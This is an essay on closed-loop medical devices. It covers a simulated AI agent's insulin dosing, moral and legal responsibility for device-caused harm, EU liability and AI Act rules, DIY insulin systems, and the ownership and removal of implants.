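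The other task combined a recurring leak with a sensor that sometimes read too high. The agent replaced the infusion set once, nearly 13 hours after the leak began, and delivery recovered from 15% to 100%. When the leak returned on the second and third days, the agent did not replace the set again but kept ordering insulin, 60 doses in all. The girl spent 11% of the time in the narrow range, compared with 45% under OpenAPS.

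The simulated pump checked each of those doses against its own limits and rejected only one, because it came too soon after the last. Fixed checks can stop an unsafe dose, but they cannot detect when a series of permitted doses is based on a wrong explanation. They still matter in such a case, because a dose large enough to work when a leak lets only 15% through would be almost seven times too large once someone fixed the leak.

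Li and colleagues also tested an agent working alongside a conventional loop that made frequent small adjustments. In three cases, the combination scored between 4 and 13 points higher than the loop alone. This would put the language model on the loop, a role people perform badly because they tire and sleep. But the agent also did far better when it had information from the person. In another leak scenario, adding meal details and the person's written reports to the device data raised its score from 55 to 98, while deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added only about 10 points. Li and colleagues ran each combination once, so the exact figures may not hold.

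## Responsibility for what the loop does

On a long drive, a man's glucose sensor begins to read 75 mg/dL too high, and his insulin system lowers his true glucose to 35. He loses consciousness, and his car hits a cyclist and breaks her leg.

The sensor, the algorithm and the driver are all causally responsible for the crash, because each helped bring it about. Only those who can understand what they are doing and choose otherwise can be morally responsible, and they may deserve blame if they choose badly. Legal responsibility means the consequences the law imposes for the harm, such as a prison sentence or a duty to pay compensation. A driver may cause a crash without deserving blame, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect that even a careful company would have missed.

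Who bears the risk also matters. A person who decides to ignore their insulin pump for an afternoon at home mostly endangers themselves, but doing so while driving also endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Drivers in Britain who use insulin must therefore check their glucose within the two hours before setting off and every two hours during the journey.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would create a "responsibility gap". Applied to a medical device, the argument runs as follows:

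1. A learning device does something that harms someone.
2. Nobody could have foreseen that it would do this.
3. Nobody could have controlled it.
4. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen and controlled it.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame.

Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, describe a similar "accountability gap". They compare two brain implants that interrupt epileptic seizures. An engineer programmed all of the first implant's responses. The second learns from the patient's brain activity and works out its own responses, so Kellmeyer and colleagues ascribe some autonomy to it. They ask whether the patient, the programmer, the company or the regulator should answer in court if the second implant misses a seizure and someone is hurt, and whether so many people share the responsibility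 that nobody can be held to account.

They count a device as autonomous if its engineer cannot predict its behaviour exactly. That test seems too easy to pass, since a pump with a failing battery is also unpredictable. They suggest that a learning device may meet their criteria for moral agency, but an insulin pump cannot understand a complaint or give its reasons. In response to the responsibility gap, they also consider the view that whoever decided how much freedom to give the algorithm remains accountable for what it does. This view seems right when applied to particular devices.

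Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40. A device with fixed settings uses this figure and caps each correction at 3 units. At a reading of 190, with a target of 110, it gives 2 units. Even if the reading is badly wrong, one correction cannot lower glucose by more than 120. The designer could work this out in advance and choose a lower cap, so premises 2 and 3 are both false.

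A learning device estimates from experience how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. During a week of infection, when insulin works poorly, its estimate falls from 40 to 20. The patient recovers, the reading is again 190, and the device gives 4 units, which take glucose down to 30. Any competent designer knows that people recover from infections, even though nobody could have predicted the day this would happen. The designer could have kept the estimate within 20% of the clinic's figure of 40. The lowest estimate would then have been 32, the dose 2.5 units and the resulting glucose 90.

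So premise 2 is true of the exact event but false of the kind of event, and premise 3 is true only at the moment of the dose. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the person could have foreseen that kind of harm, and blame seems to require no more than that.

Premise 4 is reasonable, and sometimes it does mean that nobody is to blame. Even if the designers limited what the device could learn, tested it thoroughly and warned users about the remaining risk, a rare combination of events may still hurt someone. The same can happen with a device that learns nothing, or with a well-tested drug. Even when nobody is to blame, the victim may have a claim to compensation, and the manufacturer has to find out what went wrong and fix it.

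A responsibility gap requires that nobody had any control. When many people had some control, the worry is instead about how they share responsibility, and better records of who changed what would help with that.

Kellmeyer and colleagues also argue that patients take on responsibility when they are in the loop. Suppose the epilepsy implant shows its user a traffic light that turns red when a seizure is likely. If she climbs a ladder while the light is red and falls on someone, she may be to blame. If the implant works without telling her anything, she is responsible for having agreed to it but not for any particular seizure. By the same reasoning, people with implanted defibrillators are not responsible for unnecessary shocks, because they have no way to refuse them. In the observational studies that Kellmeyer and colleagues cite, up to 13% of these patients received such shocks because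 the algorithm misclassified their heart rhythm.

A warning makes its user more responsible only if it is reliable enough to act on. A light that turns red five times a day, almost always as a false alarm, gives its user a reason to ignore it, so the designer is partly to blame when the user does.

### Variations on the driver

In the original case, the driver checked his sensor before leaving, and it showed a normal reading. In a similar English case, *Mansfield v Weetabix*, a lorry driver crashed into a shop after an illness he did not know about had lowered his glucose and impaired his driving. The Court of Appeal held that he had not been negligent. The driver in the original case knew he had diabetes, but he had no reason to suspect his sensor.

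The table shows how moral responsibility might shift as the facts change.

| Change to the case | Driver | Clinician | Manufacturer | Algorithm designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little or none, if he felt well | None, if the training was sound | To blame if careful testing would have found the sensor fault | To blame if the dose limits ignored a known kind of sensor error |
| The sensor recovers, and he ignores a low-glucose alarm ten minutes before the crash | The main share, if he could still respond | Some, if nobody taught him to stop for alarms | As before | Some, if constant false alarms had taught him to ignore them |
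| He built the algorithm from open-source code | Takes over much of the designer's role | Some, if the clinician recommended it without explaining the risks | As before, for the sensor | The volunteers who wrote the code have some, if they hid a known danger |
| An overnight software update, not the sensor, caused the false reading | Little, unless he dismissed a clear warning | None, if nobody told the clinic | The main share, for releasing it | Shares the blame if the tests were poor |

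The driver may not be to blame for ignoring the alarm, because the sensor had been wrong for some time before it recovered. If his glucose was already 45 when the alarm sounded, he may have been too confused to pull over. Blaming him would require evidence of an earlier moment when he could still think clearly and had a reason to stop, such as feeling shaky at the last junction. The pump's log would show when the alarm sounded but not whether he could think clearly at the time.

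The fact that he built the algorithm himself is not enough to blame him for the crash, because a sensor that reads 75 too high would cause dosing errors with an approved algorithm too. His choice contributed to the crash only if an approved system would have given less insulin, for instance because it had a stricter dose limit.

He had the least control over the update. He may have tapped a button to accept it, but he could not judge a change to dosing software. If he had refused an update that would have fixed a known fault, he would bear more of the responsibility.

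### Users who adjust their own stimulation

A person can also cause a crash by changing what a device does. Brown, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics*, imagine Janet, a 64-year-old with advanced Parkinson's disease and a brain stimulator she can turn up or down by thought. High stimulation steadies her hands but impairs her speech. While she is driving, her grandchildren misbehave in the back, and she turns the stimulation down so she can scold them. Her hands begin to shake. She sees debris in the road and tries to turn the stimulation back up, but this takes several seconds. She hits the debris and swerves into another car, whose driver breaks a leg.

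Brown and colleagues analyse this as a question of negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. What is reasonable for Janet depends on her treatment:

| Treatment | May she drive? |
|---|---|
| None | No, because her symptoms are severe and unpredictable |
| Constant stimulation | Yes, while it keeps working |
| Automatic adjustment | Perhaps not, because the stimulation might drop without warning |
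| Adjustment by thought | Yes, if she is skilled and avoids turning it down |

The third row is surprising because a more advanced treatment leaves Janet with fewer permissible choices than an older one. She would also have to avoid situations where a sudden loss of clear speech could endanger someone. This conclusion depends on how far the stimulation can fall. If she can drive safely at the lower limit her clinicians have set, the automatic device leaves her as free to drive as the constant one.

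The example also refines Kellmeyer and colleagues' account of patients outside the loop. Janet could be to blame for driving when she knew that automatic stimulation might suddenly drop, even though she would not be to blame for the drop itself.

The patient's clinicians have duties to her and to other road users. Brown and colleagues think she should control the device only in the clinic until she has shown through exercises that she can use it, and should repeat the exercises whenever someone reprograms it. After adequate training, most of the responsibility passes to her. But if a clinician lowers the maximum setting by mistake and she then scalds her husband while pouring coffee, she has done nothing wrong.

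This transfer is less convincing when stimulation affects judgement. In a later episode, Janet keeps the setting high at work, becomes mildly manic and starts making risky trades with her clients' money. She feels well and sees no reason to turn it down. Brown and colleagues also mention a real patient with Tourette's syndrome who controlled his stimulation with a handheld device. Above a certain level he became anxious and childlike and cowered in a corner, and he remembered nothing afterwards. Someone in that state cannot be expected to turn the stimulation down. Responsibility lies with whoever allowed the device to be set that high, at least once they know the risk.

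If Janet practises until controlling the stimulation becomes a reflex, the urge to speak might be enough to turn it down. The law does not punish urges, but a court could reasonably expect her to lock the setting before she drives, if the designers gave her a way to do so.

### What EU law requires

In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive. Under both, manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defective products whether or not they were careless, so the cyclist does not have to prove fault.

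Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it runs in a pump, on a phone or on a distant server. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely, but the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

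The directive also treats harm to oneself and harm to others differently. If the driver ignored an alarm and was injured, a court may reduce his compensation because he was partly at fault. The cyclist can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer, because a third party's fault, here the driver's, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her.

One defence closely resembles the responsibility gap. A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The test is demanding, and a company that did not think of recovery from infection could hardly claim that it was scientifically unknown.

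The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system, including by understanding its limits, overriding it and stopping it, but it does not require a person to approve each dose. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Closed-loop treatment systems need this assessment because EU device law puts them in its highest risk class. But the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it probably applies to a learning insulin algorithm but not to a brain stimulator that follows a fixed threshold.

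These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed them to 2 August 2028 and narrowed the definition of a "safety component". According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance no longer count automatically if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. This change would not cover software that doses insulin, because its failure could endanger the patient's health.

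The duties may change again before they apply. The final amendment left medical devices under the AI Act, although Parliament had proposed during negotiations to handle their AI requirements through device law. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that under this proposal devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful obligations. The industry association MedTech Europe replied in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that human oversight and the other safeguards would remain and would be checked by the bodies that already assess devices.

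In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising medical device law so that the AI Act would apply to devices only to a limited extent. Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal in a vote on 3 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports, and the member states must also agree.

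Even in their present form, the oversight duties would do more for hospital patients than for people at home. Hospitals will probably count as "deployers" of these systems and have to inform staff about human oversight, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a patient with an insulin pump has no such duties. This is fair to the patient, but it means oversight at home depends on how the manufacturer designed the device and on a person who may be asleep.

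### Do-it-yourself systems

The new liability directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This covers most volunteers who write insulin algorithms, few of whom would publish anything if they were liable for every overdose. Jansky and colleagues cite innovation researchers who describe patients' inventions as free research and development for manufacturers, but a company that builds the volunteers' code into a product also takes on the liability.

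The driver's home-built algorithm therefore leaves the cyclist with one fewer possible defendant. She can still claim against the sensor's maker if the sensor was defective, or against the driver if he was negligent, in which case his compulsory motor insurance would normally pay. The driver may have nobody to claim from if the fault lay in the code.

Doctors are in a less certain position. They usually prescribe an approved pump, an approved sensor and insulin, and the patient connects them in a way that no regulator has approved. In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised combinations of devices after one caused an insulin overdose that needed medical treatment. Clinicians' opinion has since become more favourable. An international consensus statement, published in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* in 2022, supported the use of open-source systems in clinical care and discussed the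 legal position in several countries. Such a statement is evidence of what competent doctors consider reasonable, although it does not bind a court.

What a doctor owes the patient probably depends on how involved the doctor is. A doctor who continues to care for a patient who has chosen an open-source system should explain the known risks, review the glucose data and record the conversation. A doctor who recommends the system to someone who had not considered it needs better reasons to think it suits that person. A doctor who chooses the settings or edits the code takes on part of the designer's role. Refusing any involvement with the system also carries risks, because the patient may keep using it with no one to review the results.

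Much of the case for tolerating home-built systems is that adults may take risks with their own health. That argument doesn't cover a parent who builds one for a six-year-old. The parent accepts the risk on the child's behalf, so the relevant comparison is with the other treatments the child could have.

### Property or part of the person

Who is liable for a device and who owns it are separate questions. Haddow, Harmon and Gilman (2015), in *Implantable Smart Technologies (IST)*, list ownership, control and liability among the difficult issues that implants raise. The law has tended to address these issues one at a time, treating the device as a thing for some purposes and as closely connected with the person's body for others.

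A 1983 notice from the British health department stated that an implant becomes the patient's property once it is in the body and passes to their estate when they die. It is unusual property because nobody can repossess it without an operation, which requires the patient's consent.

In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on pacemakers and defibrillators from batches with an abnormally high risk of failure. It held that courts could treat every device in such a batch as defective without proof that a particular one was faulty, and that an operation needed to replace a defective device counted as personal injury.

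Data can receive less legal protection than the body it comes from. In 2017 an Ohio judge allowed prosecutors to use records from a man's pacemaker as evidence that he had burned down his own house. A pump's log could likewise be used against a driver if it recorded an alarm that he ignored, or in his defence if it recorded no alarm.

The legal scholars Muireann Quigley and Semande Ayihongbe argued in 2018 that such devices strain the law's division between persons and things. Someone who smashes a stranger's phone owes them a replacement, but smashing an attached insulin pump may also put its user in hospital by the next morning. Compensation for the price of the pump would then miss most of the harm. Courts can recognise this by asking what injury was foreseeable, without declaring the pump part of the body.

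Patients also own less of a closed loop than it seems. Someone can own every piece of hardware in their body and still depend on a company for the software, the security updates and the equipment that adjusts the settings. Whether an implant's processing takes place inside the patient or on the other side of the world greatly affects what the patient controls, although a lawyer whom Haddow and colleagues interviewed thought it made no difference to how "smart" the implant was.

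### When the trial ends or the company fails

Companies sometimes stop supporting devices that people still use. Second Sight, an American firm, ended support for its retinal implants around 2020, leaving more than 350 users without repairs or upgrades. When Johnson & Johnson closed its insulin pump business, Animas, in 2017, it arranged for another company to offer replacement pumps to about 90,000 users. Users of an external pump can switch to a competitor's product in an afternoon, but replacing an implant requires surgery, and there may be no competing product.

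Removing an implant is not always safe. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications on removing brain and spinal implants. Medical complications, most often infection, were a reason for removal in 83% of the publications, and hardware faults were a reason in 44%. A few people with Parkinson's disease nearly died in intensive care from withdrawal crises after losing their stimulators. Psychological harm is harder to assess because most of the studies that described it had not properly examined the patients before implantation.

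The best-known case is Patient R, whose experimental implant predicted her epileptic seizures. The company behind it ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant although she wanted to keep it. She was confused and anxious afterwards, and said she had lost "a part of me".

In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) ask whether people in her position are bound by the consent form they signed at the start, which usually says the device will be removed when the study ends. They argue that such consent can be fully informed by ordinary standards and still lose its authority, because the person gave it without knowing what living with the device would be like, and has since come to depend on it and experience it as part of how they act. They recommend asking for consent again at intervals and separating the decision to leave a study from the decision to have the implant removed.

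The second recommendation is clearly sensible. Ordinary medical ethics, though, already mostly settles how much authority the original consent has. A competent adult can refuse an operation on the day, whatever they signed three years earlier and whether or not the device feels like part of them. Patient R's difficulty was that refusing would have left her with an implant that nobody maintained, so a right to keep a device is of little use unless someone has a duty to support it.

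The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on research ethics, places part of that duty on sponsors and researchers. Since its 2024 revision, it has required them to arrange before a trial how participants who still need a beneficial and reasonably safe treatment will get it afterwards, unless an ethics committee approves an exception. A good argument for this is that sponsors take on a duty when they invite participants to depend on a device and learn from the results, much as Janet's clinicians took on a duty to train her when they gave her a stimulator. The usual objection, that lifelong support would make trials too expensive for small companies, has some merit, but without such a duty the cost falls on the participants, who are least able to plan for it.

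A bankrupt company cannot carry out its duties, however clear they are, so the money for them has to be set aside beforehand, through insurance or a fund that the company's creditors cannot claim. Companies could also deposit their software and technical documents with a third party, so that hospitals or other engineers could take over. Health systems and insurers that agreed to pay for a marketed implant also have a reason to pay for its upkeep.

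Such arrangements would still have to define what counts as benefit. Vooijs and colleagues describe a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulator did not improve her symptoms but made her noticeably happier, and she asked her doctors to leave it on. Under a rule that promises support only for treatments that work as intended, she would have no claim to that support.
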